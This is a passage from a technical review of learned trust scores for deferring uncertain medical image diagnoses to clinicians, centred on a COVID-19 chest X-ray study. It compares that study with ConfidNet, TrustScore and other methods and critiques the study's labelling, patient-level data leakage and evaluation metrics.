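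Gharoun and colleagues report areas above 0.99 for their trust models at this threshold, but a model that merely copied the entropy threshold could do as well. When they removed the entropy from the inputs, the area fell only slightly, to between 0.97 and 0.99. The trust models could still be copying the threshold, because they receive the same feature vector that the base classifier uses to compute its probabilities and can learn to approximate the entropy from it.

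They also found that adding entropy hardly changed the share of deferred cases in which the diagnosis was wrong, and suggest that entropy may add little to the trust model's ability to recognise errors. This fits the suspicion that entropy mainly helps to reproduce the threshold.

A better test would use only the 480 cases that pass the threshold and measure how well the trust score separates the 470 correct diagnoses from the ten wrong ones. A trust model that had merely copied the threshold would score about 0.5.

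The training gives little weight to those ten confident errors. Gharoun and colleagues use class weights, which make mistakes on the rarer label count for more. But the weights balance trustworthy cases against untrustworthy ones as a whole, and confident errors make up only 10 of the 530 untrustworthy cases. The trust model could therefore misjudge all ten with little increase in its training loss.

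### Labelling by correctness alone

An alternative is to give a case the label 1 whenever the diagnosis is right, regardless of the entropy. The trust model's output then estimates the probability that the diagnosis is right, which Chow's rule requires. After training, the hospital applies its threshold to this output.

This lets a correct but uncertain diagnosis such as F pass if diagnoses on X-rays with similar feature vectors are usually right. It also lets the hospital change its review rate by moving the threshold, without retraining. Under the rule that Gharoun and colleagues use, a new τ changes the labels, so they had to train separate trust models for each of their five thresholds.

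Class weights would complicate the reading of the output. If errors count $w$ times as much as right diagnoses in training, a case with a true chance $p$ of being right gets the output

$$q = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}$$

In the example above, 91% of the diagnoses are right, and balancing the two labels requires a weight of about 10. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a 91% chance of being right. The weighting keeps the cases in the same order, but a hospital that read 0.5 as an even chance of being right would set its threshold badly.

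One argument for keeping the entropy condition is that the trust model is also a neural network and may be overconfident, so a second check adds some safety. But the hospital can apply that check without building it into the labels. It can train the trust model on correctness alone, then accept a case only if the trust score is high enough and the entropy is low enough. The trust model is then trained only to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, and the hospital can adjust either threshold later.

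### ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no label with a number. Its second network, ConfidNet, takes in the base classifier's internal features and predicts the probability that the base classifier gave to the true class. This probability is easy to look up during training because the true class is known. In case A, the base classifier gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.998, so the target is 0.998. In case C, it gave 0.990 to "no COVID-19" and 0.010 to the true diagnosis, so the target is 0.010.

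With two classes, the target is above 0.5 for every correct diagnosis and below 0.5 for every incorrect one. With $K$ classes, a target above 0.5 means the prediction is correct and a target below $1/K$ means it is incorrect, but for values in between it can be either.

Corbière and colleagues chose this target because errors are scarce, and the probability distinguishes a near miss at 0.45 from a confident error at 0.01, while a yes-or-no label treats them alike. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the same reason. The gain over correctness labels was small. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well a score picks out errors, ConfidNet reached 49.9 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 48.0 for correctness labels, and 50.5 on road scenes, compared with 49.0.

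Like Gharoun and colleagues' label, the target wrongly marks down correct but uncertain diagnoses. For example, if one group of X-rays has a confidence of 0.6 and all its diagnoses are right, while another has a confidence of 0.97 and 15% of its diagnoses are wrong, the average target is 0.6 for the first group and about 0.83 for the second. A well-trained ConfidNet would therefore send the first group to the clinician before the second, even though the first contains no errors.

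Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing the target by the probability of the predicted class, which gives every correct prediction a target of 1 and removes this problem. That version did about one point worse on CIFAR-10 and about one point better on the road scenes, where each pixel is a case and there are many errors.

ConfidNet can also learn its own features from the image. After training it on the existing features, Corbière and colleagues copy the layers that extract those features and adjust the copy to improve the confidence score. The original layers stay the same, so the diagnoses do not change. In principle, the adjusted copy could pick up details that the original layers discard, which Gharoun and colleagues' trust model cannot do. The adjustment added one or two points on the same measure. Making ConfidNet itself deeper brought no benefit, according to *Confidence Estimation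 via Auxiliary Models* (2020).

### TrustScore: comparing distances to known cases

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, need no second network. Their TrustScore measures how far the new case lies from labelled training cases. In the version that Bernhardt and colleagues describe, the distances are between feature vectors:

$$\text{TrustScore} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest training case of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class}}$$

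Suppose the base classifier diagnoses "no COVID-19". If the nearest training X-ray without COVID-19 is 2 units away and the nearest with COVID-19 is 4 units away, the score is 4/2 = 2, which supports the diagnosis. If the distances are swapped, the score is 2/4 = 0.5 and the hospital has reason to defer, however confident the base classifier was.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high TrustScore on a case probably agrees with the best possible classifier. A high score does not rule out errors that even the best possible classifier would make, such as missing an infection that does not show on the X-ray.

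Corbière and colleagues object that searching a large training set for the nearest cases takes a lot of time and memory, and that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Both problems could matter for 256-number vectors from tens of thousands of X-rays.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the two approaches. It trains a model to compute a trust score from the classifier's probabilities and a new case's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class.

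### DEGRE: a gating network over an ensemble

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust model for ensembles of three or five networks that classify medical images. Its "gating network" takes two inputs for each image: the ensemble's largest averaged probability and its predictive entropy. It learns from labels that mark whether the ensemble was correct, and it estimates the chance that the ensemble's diagnosis is wrong.

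Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe the largest probability as the ensemble's consensus and the entropy as its internal disagreement. But they compute the entropy from the averaged probabilities, which do not show how much the networks disagree.

With two classes, the largest probability determines the entropy, so the gating network effectively has only one input. Unless it learns that some higher confidences are less reliable than some lower ones, it defers the same cases as a confidence threshold at the same coverage.

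DEGRE also chooses the threshold automatically. The hospital sets a target accuracy for accepted cases and a target review rate, then assigns a weight to each and to calibration. The system picks the threshold with the smallest weighted shortfall. Oddly, the formula penalises a review rate below the target as much as one above it, so the system may send clinicians extra cases even after meeting the accuracy target.

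*Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses real disagreement between networks as an input to its trust models. Its ten networks recognise physical activities from phone sensors, and each has its own trust model, which learns from correctness labels. The trust model's inputs include the share of the other active networks that agree with the prediction, the highest confidence among those that disagree, and a ratio of distances in feature space, much like TrustScore. This richer set of inputs could be adapted to an ensemble that reads X-rays.

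The methods also differ in which cases they learn from:

| Method | Takes in | Predicts | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gharoun and colleagues' trust model | Feature vector and entropy | Whether the diagnosis is both right and confident | The base classifier's training cases |
| ConfidNet | Internal features | Probability given to the true class | The base classifier's training cases, in the main version |
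| TrustScore | Distances between feature vectors | Nothing; it is a fixed formula | Labelled cases, with no errors needed |
| DEGRE | Largest averaged probability and entropy | Chance of an error | Held-out cases |
| Lee and colleagues' trust models | Features, probabilities and agreement between networks | Whether the prediction is right | The base networks' training cases |

### Too few errors to learn from

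Gharoun and colleagues train both networks on the same X-rays, without the safeguard that Wolpert built into stacking. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) warns that a second-level model trained this way will overfit, learning patterns that do not hold for new cases.

The base classifier has already adjusted its weights to fit the training X-rays, so it makes fewer errors on them than on new ones. This gives the trust model fewer errors to learn from. One network that Corbière and colleagues used misclassified 4.4% of its training images from CIFAR-100, but 34.0% of images it had not seen.

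Confident errors may be rarer still. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays. The base classifier is wrong on 1% of the cases it trained on and on 8% of new ones. Confident errors make up 0.05% of the training cases and 0.6% of new ones. The number available to the trust model depends on how the designers use the X-rays:

| Source of the trust model's training cases | Cases | Errors | Confident errors |
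|---|---|---|---|
| The same X-rays that trained the base classifier | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| A held-out fifth of the X-rays | 2,000 | 160 | 12 |
| Out-of-fold predictions for all the X-rays | 10,000 | 800 | 60 |

Five examples are far too few for a network with 257 inputs to learn what confident errors have in common. They may also be unusual, because an X-ray that the base classifier failed to fit even after training on it may be mislabeled. The trust model would also learn a rate of confident errors twelve times lower than the rate in use.

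Holding out some of the X-rays shows how the base classifier performs on images it hasn't seen, but it leaves fewer for training, and the classifier may still make few errors on a small held-out set. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of their images. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the error-finding score dropped from 57.3 to 33.4 because the network made very few mistakes on the held-out set. On CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified a third of the unseen images, the score rose slightly, from 73.7 to 73.9.

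Out-of-fold prediction avoids most of this trade-off. Ting and Witten set out the procedure for stacking, and with five groups of X-rays it works as follows:

1. Divide the 10,000 X-rays into five groups of about 2,000, keeping all images of the same patient together.
2. Train a base classifier on four of the groups and record its diagnosis and entropy for each X-ray in the remaining group.
3. Repeat until every X-ray has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
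4. Label all 10,000 predictions and train the trust model on them.
5. Train a final base classifier on all 10,000 X-rays for use in the hospital.

Keeping each patient's images together matters because, once a classifier has been trained on one X-ray of a patient, another X-ray of that patient may be unusually easy for it to classify. Gharoun and colleagues used a collection of 84,818 images from 45,342 patients, nearly two per patient.

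The main drawback is that the designers train the base classifier six times instead of once. This would take little compute for a single small network working from fixed feature vectors, but an ensemble of 30 would mean training 180 networks. The trust model also learns from the errors of five temporary classifiers but then scores the predictions of a sixth. This final classifier has more training data and should make slightly fewer errors, so the trust scores will tend to be slightly too low.

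### The steep slope loss

Another response to the shortage is to change the penalty for misjudging an error. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, studied trust models on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. They labelled predictions only by whether they were correct, and trained the trust model on the same photographs as the base classifier, which classified 83.9% of the test set correctly.

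When trained with cross-entropy loss, the standard training penalty, the trust model accepted more than 99.9% of the right predictions but flagged only 0.02% of the wrong ones. ConfidNet's method flagged none of the wrong predictions, partly because Luo and colleagues followed its convention of calling a prediction untrustworthy only if the score is below one divided by the number of classes, here 0.001.

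The steep slope loss makes it expensive to trust a wrong prediction. If $z$ is the trust model's raw output, with positive values meaning trust, the penalty is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha^{+}u} - e^{-\alpha^{+}} & \text{if the prediction is right} \\ e^{\alpha^{-}u} - e^{-\alpha^{-}} & \text{if the prediction is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{z}{1+|z|}$$

The fraction $u$ always lies between −1 and 1, which bounds the penalty. Luo and colleagues print the opposite signs in front of $u$, which would reward trust in wrong predictions, but their description matches the version above.

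The constants $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$, which were 1 and 3 in the main experiment, set the steepness of the two curves. With these values, the penalty is at most 2.35 for completely distrusting a right prediction and at most 20.0, or 8.5 times as much, for completely trusting a wrong one. The larger penalty offsets the much smaller number of wrong predictions.

On the 50,000 test photographs, the trust model now flagged 38% of the wrong predictions (about 3,100 of 8,050) and accepted 88% of the right ones, needlessly deferring about 5,200. The error rate among accepted predictions fell from 16% to 12%. The area under the curve for finding errors rose from 0.52 to 0.74, so the new loss improved how the model ranked the cases rather than only moving the cut-off.

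However, an area of 0.52 is barely better than guessing, so the standard loss is a weak baseline. The ImageNet comparison does not include the base classifier's plain confidence or use a trust model trained on held-out photographs. It therefore does not show whether the steep slope would still help once the trust model had enough errors to learn from.

A trust model can also flag a low share of errors because its cut-off is badly placed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the base classifier was right 99.1% of the time. Even with the steep slope loss, the trust model flagged none of the errors at the standard cut-off of 0.5. Yet it ranked the cases almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99. A stricter cut-off that still accepted 95% of the right predictions would have let through only about 2% of the wrong ones.

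## The COVID-19 chest X-ray experiment

Gharoun and colleagues tested their trust model on a public collection of 84,818 chest X-rays from 45,342 patients at several institutions. Wu, Tai and colleagues assembled the collection, discarding side views, faulty images and duplicates (*COVIDx CXR-4*, 2023). About 77% of the images (65,681) come from patients with COVID-19. A program that always answered "COVID-19" would be about 77% accurate on this collection, so an accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it sounds.

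### The networks and the random splits

The experiment used three large pretrained networks, one at a time, to produce the feature vectors. EfficientNetB0 and Big Transfer are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small groups of neighbouring pixels. The third, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Gharoun and colleagues used three networks so that the results would not depend too much on how any one network had been trained.

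All three feature extractors were pretrained on general image collections. Asgharnezhad and colleagues had already trained their COVID-19 classifier 100 times on features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and 100 times on features from one pretrained on chest X-rays. The classifier was more accurate with the X-ray network's features and its results varied less, so a feature extractor pretrained on X-rays might improve on the figures below.

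For each extractor, Gharoun and colleagues built three base classifiers: a single network with 100 dropout passes, an ensemble of 30 networks, and the same ensemble with dropout left on. They labelled the predictions of all nine classifiers at each of the five values of τ and designed trust models with and without entropy as an input, giving 90 combinations.

They then repeated the training and testing 30 times and reported the average results. Each time, they set aside a random 20% to 40% of the images for testing, keeping the proportion of COVID-19 cases the same in the training and test sets. The repeats show how much the results depend on which images are chosen for testing, but not how well the system would work on images from other collections, because all 30 test sets come from the same collection and share many images.

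Gharoun and colleagues chose the layout of each single network by comparing candidates on a test set drawn from these same images, so later test sets include images that influenced the choice. This leakage probably has only a slight effect, because there are tens of thousands of images and the researchers were choosing only a layout.

The published rates imply that all nine base classifiers were right on 90% to 92% of the test images.

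### How the experiment counts success

The forerunner of the scoring system is the four-way table that Asgharnezhad and colleagues use, which sorts predictions into right or wrong and confident or uncertain. They compute four rates from it:

- Uncertainty sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that the threshold flags.
- Uncertainty specificity is the share of right predictions that it accepts, which was 70% to 78% at a threshold of 0.3.
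- Uncertainty precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong.
- Uncertainty accuracy is the share of all cases that are either right and accepted or wrong and flagged.

Uncertainty accuracy is a poor measure. It was between 71% and 78% at the same threshold, but a system that flagged nothing would have scored about 94%, because the classifier was right that often.

Gharoun and colleagues extend the table to two models. They compare the diagnosis with the truth, and the trust flag with the label it was supposed to predict. Each comparison has four possible outcomes, which makes 16 combinations. Four of these cannot occur, because their rule never labels a wrong diagnosis as trustworthy. They calculate eight rates from the other 12. The values below are for their worked example, the vision transformer with dropout at τ = 0.1.

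| Name in the paper | Plain meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident accuracy rate (CAR) | Share of all cases that are right, confident and accepted | 46.8% |
| Confident precision rate (CPR) | Share of right diagnoses that are confident and accepted | 51.1% |
| Trust precision rate (TPR) | Share of accepted cases that are both right and confident | 96.9% |
| False trust rate (FTR) | Share of all cases that are wrong and accepted | 0.46% |
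| Review alert ratio (RAR) | Share of all cases deferred, the review rate | 51.7% |
| Miscalibration review ratio (MRR) | Share of deferred cases that are right but uncertain | 82.6% |
| True review ratio (TRR) | Share of deferred cases that are wrong | 15.5% |
| False review ratio (FRR) | Share of deferred cases that are right and confident | 1.9% |

Several of these names are misleading. TPR here means trust precision rate, but in medicine and machine learning it almost always means true positive rate, the share of infected patients that a test detects. The 96.9% is therefore not a detection rate. Most of the remaining 3.1% are correct diagnoses whose entropy was slightly above τ.

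The confident precision rate measures the share of correct diagnoses that the model makes confidently, which isn't precision in the usual sense either. Gharoun and colleagues write that a value near 1 means the model's confident predictions are almost always right, but their formula divides by all correct diagnoses, not by all confident predictions.

"Miscalibration" is also the wrong word for a correct diagnosis with high entropy. A calibrated classifier that gives ten X-rays a confidence of 0.9 should be right on nine of them, and all ten predictions have an entropy of about 0.47. At τ = 0.1, the nine correct predictions would count as miscalibrated even though the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy exactly.

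The false trust rate needs the most careful interpretation because it is a share of all cases, including deferred ones. A system can lower it just by deferring more cases, and would reach zero by deferring them all, so the false trust rate means little without the review rate.

### What happens to 10,000 X-rays

Applying the average rates to 10,000 images gives the following counts:

| | Accepted | Deferred |
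|---|---|---|
| Right, entropy at most 0.1 | 4,685 | 100 |
| Right, entropy above 0.1 | 103 | 4,268 |
| Wrong | 46 | 798 |
| **Total** | **4,834** | **5,166** |

The system defers 798 of the base classifier's 844 errors, or about 95%. The classifier misdiagnoses 1% of the accepted cases, compared with 8.4% of all 10,000. Deferring the same number of X-rays at random would have caught about 436 errors.

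The drawback is that clinicians would have to review more than half the images. They would read 6.5 X-rays for every error they had a chance to correct, since the classifier was already right on 85% of the deferred images. An ideal system would have deferred only the 844 misclassified images.

These are averages, and the review rate varied between splits, with a reported spread of 5.6 percentage points around the mean. For a hospital that reads 10,000 X-rays, that is about 560 more or fewer reviews.

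The eight rates do not separate missed infections from false alarms, which matter very differently to a hospital. How the errors divide can be estimated from the base classifier's F1 score of 87.0%. For each class, an F1 score combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its diagnoses that are correct. With 844 errors, the score would have to be about 94% or 95% for "COVID-19" and no higher than 84% for "no COVID-19". A score of 87.0% therefore fits an average of the two, which would imply roughly 170 to 200 missed infections and about 650 false alarms.

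The classifier thus recognises 97% or 98% of the images from infected patients but only about 71% of the others. The same calculation does not give the number of missed infections among the 46 accepted errors. If most were missed infections, the system would be considerably more dangerous than a false trust rate of 0.46% suggests.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Gharoun and colleagues also give the rates for the other four values of τ, each with its own trust model. The table lists them from the most lenient to the strictest, again for 10,000 X-rays with the vision transformer and dropout. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

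| τ | Deferred | Errors deferred | Errors accepted | Reviews per error caught | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,272 | 577 | 267 | 3.9 | |
| 0.3 | 3,079 | 668 | 175 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3,990 | 741 | 103 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 5,166 | 798 | 46 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 6,069 | 822 | 22 | 7.4 | 38 |

At τ = 0.4, clinicians would review less than half as many X-rays as at τ = 0.1, but the system would accept 267 wrong diagnoses instead of 46. Lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.1 requires an average of about 13 extra reviews for each extra error caught, rising from 9 for the first step to 21 for the last.

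Gharoun and colleagues advise lower thresholds where the stakes are high. The last column can be used to make that advice more exact. A hospital should keep lowering the threshold as long as catching another error is worth the extra reviews. Suppose, as before, that a missed infection is as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews and a false alarm as bad as 10. If about a fifth of the extra errors caught are missed infections, catching an extra error is worth 18 reviews on average. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would then be worthwhile, but lowering it further to 0.1 would not. If missed infections were considered worse, or made up more of the errors, 0.1 or even 0.05 could be right.

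### Dropout and ensembles at the same review rate

The ensembles had the lowest false trust rates in the experiment. At τ = 0.1, the vision transformer ensemble accepted 17 errors per 10,000 X-rays, compared with 46 for dropout. But it also deferred more cases, 5,783 to dropout's 5,166. Gharoun and colleagues conclude that dropout offers the best balance between performance and computation.

The comparison at equal τ is unfair to the ensemble. Separately trained networks disagree more than dropout passes do, and averaging them pulls the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Entropy rises, so the same τ is a stricter test for an ensemble. A fairer comparison takes the ensemble's review rate at each τ and estimates, by interpolating between dropout's own results, how many errors dropout would accept at that rate:

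| Ensemble's τ | Review rate | Errors accepted, ensemble | Errors accepted, dropout (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.8% | 17 | about 30 |
| 0.2 | 43.6% | 56 | about 85 |
| 0.3 | 32.6% | 120 | about 160 |

The ensemble accepts fewer errors at every review rate in the table. This is partly because its base classifier is slightly better, with about 760 errors per 10,000 instead of 844, and partly because it defers a larger share of its errors. Its review rate was also much steadier, with a spread of 1.2 percentage points across the splits, so a hospital could plan its staffing more easily. Dropout has the advantage of needing only one network instead of 30.

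Another apparent argument for dropout is probably an artefact. Gharoun and colleagues report an area under the curve for recognising COVID-19 of 94% with dropout and 85% with the ensemble, and suggest that weaker networks in the ensemble lowered its figure. But the ensemble was more accurate than dropout. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it recognised about 99% of the infected images and 71% of the others, an average of 85%. An area computed from yes-or-no diagnoses always equals that average, so the ensemble's figure seems to come from its diagnoses and not from its probabilities. If so, it cannot be compared with dropout's.

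### Taking the entropy away

To find out what the entropy score contributes, Gharoun and colleagues retrained the trust models on the feature vectors alone. For the vision transformer with dropout at τ = 0.1, the trust model's F1 score fell from 97.5% to 91.1%, and the false trust rate rose from 0.46% to 0.78%. The false trust rate rose in all nine combinations of extractor and uncertainty method.

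They take this as evidence that entropy helps the trust model distinguish trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones. Counts per 10,000 X-rays give a more precise picture:

| | With entropy | Without entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 5,166 | 4,957 |
| Wrong, but accepted | 46 | 78 |
| Right but uncertain, accepted | 103 | 413 |
| Right and confident, deferred | 100 | 399 |

Without entropy as an input, the trust model's predictions differ from its labels on 890 cases instead of 249. Only 32 of the 641 additional mistakes are wrong diagnoses that it accepts. The other 609 are correct diagnoses that it places on the wrong side of the entropy threshold τ, as expected without that input. In over half of these, it accepts a diagnosis whose entropy is above τ, which does no harm because the diagnosis is correct. F1 therefore falls mostly because the trust model reproduces the threshold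 less accurately.

The increase from 46 to 78 accepted errors matters more, but the version without entropy also sends 209 fewer cases to clinicians. Between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, catching each additional error takes about 21 more reviews. At that rate, the 209 fewer reviews would account for about ten of the 32 additional errors. Entropy seems to help catch the other 20 or so, a modest benefit compared with the change of more than six points in F1.

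### Two versions and a missing comparison

All these results come from a paper that Gharoun and colleagues posted in September 2024. The paper compares extractors, uncertainty methods, values of τ and inputs, but never compares the trust model with a plain entropy threshold. A threshold alone also defers most errors, so the 95% of errors caught cannot be credited to the trust model without that comparison.

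In the 10,000-image example, a plain threshold at τ = 0.1 would accept the 4,785 diagnoses that are right and confident, nearly the same number of right diagnoses as the trust model accepts (4,788). It would also accept every confident error, so the trust model's benefit is roughly the number of confident errors minus 46. The number of confident errors cannot be calculated from the published rates because the scoring system puts all wrong diagnoses in one category, whatever their entropy.

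The September 2024 results are compatible with either a small or a very large improvement from the trust model. If the base classifier were perfectly calibrated, at most 1.3% of the predictions that pass the threshold would be wrong on average, or about 63 X-rays, and the trust model would have removed no more than 17 errors. If the base classifier were overconfident and 300 of its 844 errors had passed the threshold, the trust model would have removed about 250.

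In October 2025, the four researchers posted a revision, retitled *Beyond Uncertainty Quantification*, that added the comparison between the trust model and the threshold method. According to the abstract, they tested several values of τ and several extractors, and found that the trust model "significantly reduces confidently incorrect predictions". The abstract does not give the size of the reduction.

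It also does not mention whether both methods deferred the same number of cases. The labelling rule leads a trust model to defer more cases than a plain threshold at the same τ, so the trust model would accept fewer confident errors even if the extra cases were chosen at random.

A fair test would tighten the plain threshold until it deferred as many X-rays as the trust model, 5,166 in the example, and then count the errors each method accepted. If Gharoun and colleagues compared the methods at the same τ, their result shows that the trust model catches some high-confidence errors, but not that a hospital gains more from it than from a slightly stricter threshold.

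### The same patient in training and testing

The dataset has nearly two images per patient, so a random split can put one of a patient's X-rays in the training set and another in the test set. The classifier may then recognise the patient. In a hospital, most patients would not have been in the training set.

Wu and colleagues published the collection with official training, validation and test sets, divided by patient so that no one's images appear in more than one set. Gharoun and colleagues drew their own random splits instead. They describe balancing these by diagnosis but do not mention keeping each patient's images together.

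If they split the data by image, the training and test sets would share many patients. Suppose a patient has three X-rays and 30% of all images go into the test set. If one of the three is in the test set, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set.

The overlap would also be greater among infected patients. Wu and colleagues' counts work out to 2.4 images per infected patient but only 1.1 per uninfected patient, and imply that only about ten people have images in both classes. Recognising a patient from the training set would therefore almost always reveal the right diagnosis, usually COVID-19. The main effect would be to make missed infections, the errors a hospital most needs to know about, look rarer than they are.

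Other collections have the same weakness. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines a set of 29,083 chest X-rays in which 6,074 patients have more than one image. All eight diagnostic labels are identical across each patient's images, even for hospital stays years apart, so splitting the set by image puts images of the same patient, with the same labels, in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient is a simple fix, and *CovidAID* (2020) used it for this reason early in the pandemic, although its much smaller collection left only 19 COVID-19 patients to test on.

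A careless split inflates the results more when a patient's images are more alike. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) measured the effect on optical scans of retinas and of breast tissue by training the same network on the same data with both kinds of split. Splitting by image raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, by 0.07 to 0.12 in three cases and by 0.43 in a fourth.

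Brain scans have produced larger distortions. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues in which random splits of MRI slices inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. *More slices, less truth* found a similar pattern across published MRI studies. Accuracy was usually above 95% when test images were chosen at random and between 60% and 90% when they came from patients who were not in the training data. This comparison is less controlled because the studies also differed in their diseases and methods.

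Any inflation in the COVID-19 experiment was probably smaller than in the brain scans, because two chest X-rays of one patient taken days apart can differ in posture, exposure and the state of the disease, while neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical. It may still not have been negligible. The *Eye-Specific Supervision* paper also cites work that lists patient overlap among the main reasons early COVID-19 imaging models failed in clinical practice.

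Patient overlap between the training and test sets would inflate the measured performance of both the base classifier and the trust model. More of the classifier's confident diagnoses would be correct, so fewer confident errors would reach the trust model. The trust model could also learn to accept feature vectors that resemble those of patients in its training data. Both effects would lower the false trust rate on the test set, but not on new patients. Repeating the experiment 30 times does not correct for this, because every repeat would have the same overlap.

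The smaller experiment by Asgharnezhad and colleagues seems to have avoided the problem. Its 522 images came from 391 patients with COVID-19 and 131 people without it, or one image per person.

Gharoun and colleagues could find out whether patient overlap affected their results by rerunning the experiment on the official sets, which would take only modest computation because the large feature extractors need no retraining. The results would look worse even if overlap had made no difference. Half of the official test images come from uninfected patients, compared with 23% in the random splits, and the base classifier is much less accurate on these images. If it recognised 97% or 98% of infected cases and 71% of uninfected ones, as its scores imply, its accuracy would drop from about 92% to about 84%.

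## Does learned trust find errors better than plain confidence?

The published rates from the COVID-19 experiment don't show how much the trust model adds to a plain threshold. Other researchers have compared learned scores with plain confidence directly, but their results depend heavily on how they set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison requires

Designers should compute learned trust and plain confidence for the same diagnoses from the same base classifier. If the trust score comes with a larger or retrained classifier, fewer errors may get through because that classifier made fewer. Designers should also defer the same number of cases with each score, since even random deferral catches more errors when more cases go to clinicians. They should train the trust model and set the thresholds on one group of patients, then count errors on another.

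Plain confidence must also be computed with enough numerical precision. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that rounding can make it worse at finding errors. Softmax outputs are usually stored with 32 bits, and at that precision many very confident ones round to exactly 1, so those cases can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the area under the curve for finding errors was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. A trust model that scored 0.90 would beat plain confidence computed with 32 bits but not with 64.

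A trust model trained on held-out cases also uses labelled images that could have gone into training a better base classifier. A strict comparison would therefore take the plain confidence score from a classifier trained on all the training images, including those used for the trust model.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how a deferral system performs at every threshold. The researcher ranks the test cases by confidence and accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on. At each step, the researcher plots the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) against coverage. For the ten invented X-rays used earlier, the risk is 0% at 20% coverage, 40% at 50%, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%.

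The area under this curve is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It is 0.26 for the ten X-rays. An ideal ranking of the same diagnoses would give 0.11, and a random one would give 0.40 on average.

Errors near the top of the ranking dominate this area. Case C, the wrong diagnosis in third place, contributes 0.14 of the 0.26, while case J, the wrong diagnosis in last place, contributes 0.01. C counts at every coverage level from 30% up, and it counts most when there are few other accepted cases to dilute it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this weight is excessive and proposes dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. That quantity is the false trust rate. Its average over all coverage levels, called the generalised area here, has a simple formula:

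$$\text{generalised area} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the base classifier's accuracy and $A$ is the area under the curve for finding errors.

Under this formula, a confidence score can look better than it is because its classifier is more accurate. Suppose two classifiers both have an $A$ of 0.85, so their scores separate right from wrong predictions equally well. If one is 90% accurate and the other 95%, the first has a generalised area of 0.0185 and the second less than half that, 0.0084. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that the ordinary risk-coverage curve has the same problem, particularly for ensembles, which usually make fewer errors than a single network. They therefore compare scores by $A$.

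Jaeger and colleagues object that $A$ can also be misleading. If a change to the classifier makes it misdiagnose some obviously blurred images with low confidence, $A$ may rise because the new errors are easy to find, even though patients are no better off. They prefer the ordinary risk-coverage area, which rewards both preventing errors and catching them.

The two measures suit different decisions. A hospital choosing between complete systems should care about every error that gets through, however the others were prevented. If it already has a base classifier and is considering adding a trust model, it needs to know whether the new score ranks the same diagnoses better. In either case, the most useful figure is the number of errors accepted at the review rate the hospital has the capacity for, because an area under a curve averages over many review rates the hospital would never use.

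### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues ran the main test of this question on medical images. They compared plain softmax confidence with eight alternatives, including dropout, three-network ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet (the second network that predicts the true class's probability). Most of the others also averaged over plausible network weights or measured distance from known classes.

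The six datasets were:

- 26,684 chest X-rays, some with signs of pneumonia
- retinal photographs from a diabetes screening collection
- 780 breast ultrasound scans
- small images of colon tissue
- small images of kidney cells
- small images of abdominal organs from CT scans

Where they could, the researchers kept the network design and the use of dropout in training the same for all scores. They repeated the training five times.

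No alternative consistently beat plain confidence. The area under the ROC curve for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, which is well above chance. But on most datasets, a threshold that accepted 80% of correct predictions also accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

TrustScore did significantly worse than plain confidence on the chest X-rays, and it also did badly on the kidney cells. In both datasets, the feature vectors of different classes overlapped more than in the other datasets, and a score based on distances between classes depends on those classes being separate. This overlap could also affect the COVID-19 trust model, which relies on feature vectors too, although a trained network can use them more flexibly than a ratio of two distances can.

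An ensemble recognised pneumonia slightly better than a single network, with an area under the curve of 0.877 compared with 0.871 for the single network and 0.873 with dropout. But Bernhardt and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor dropout consistently detected errors better than plain confidence when they used measures that account for accuracy. The result held with two other network designs.

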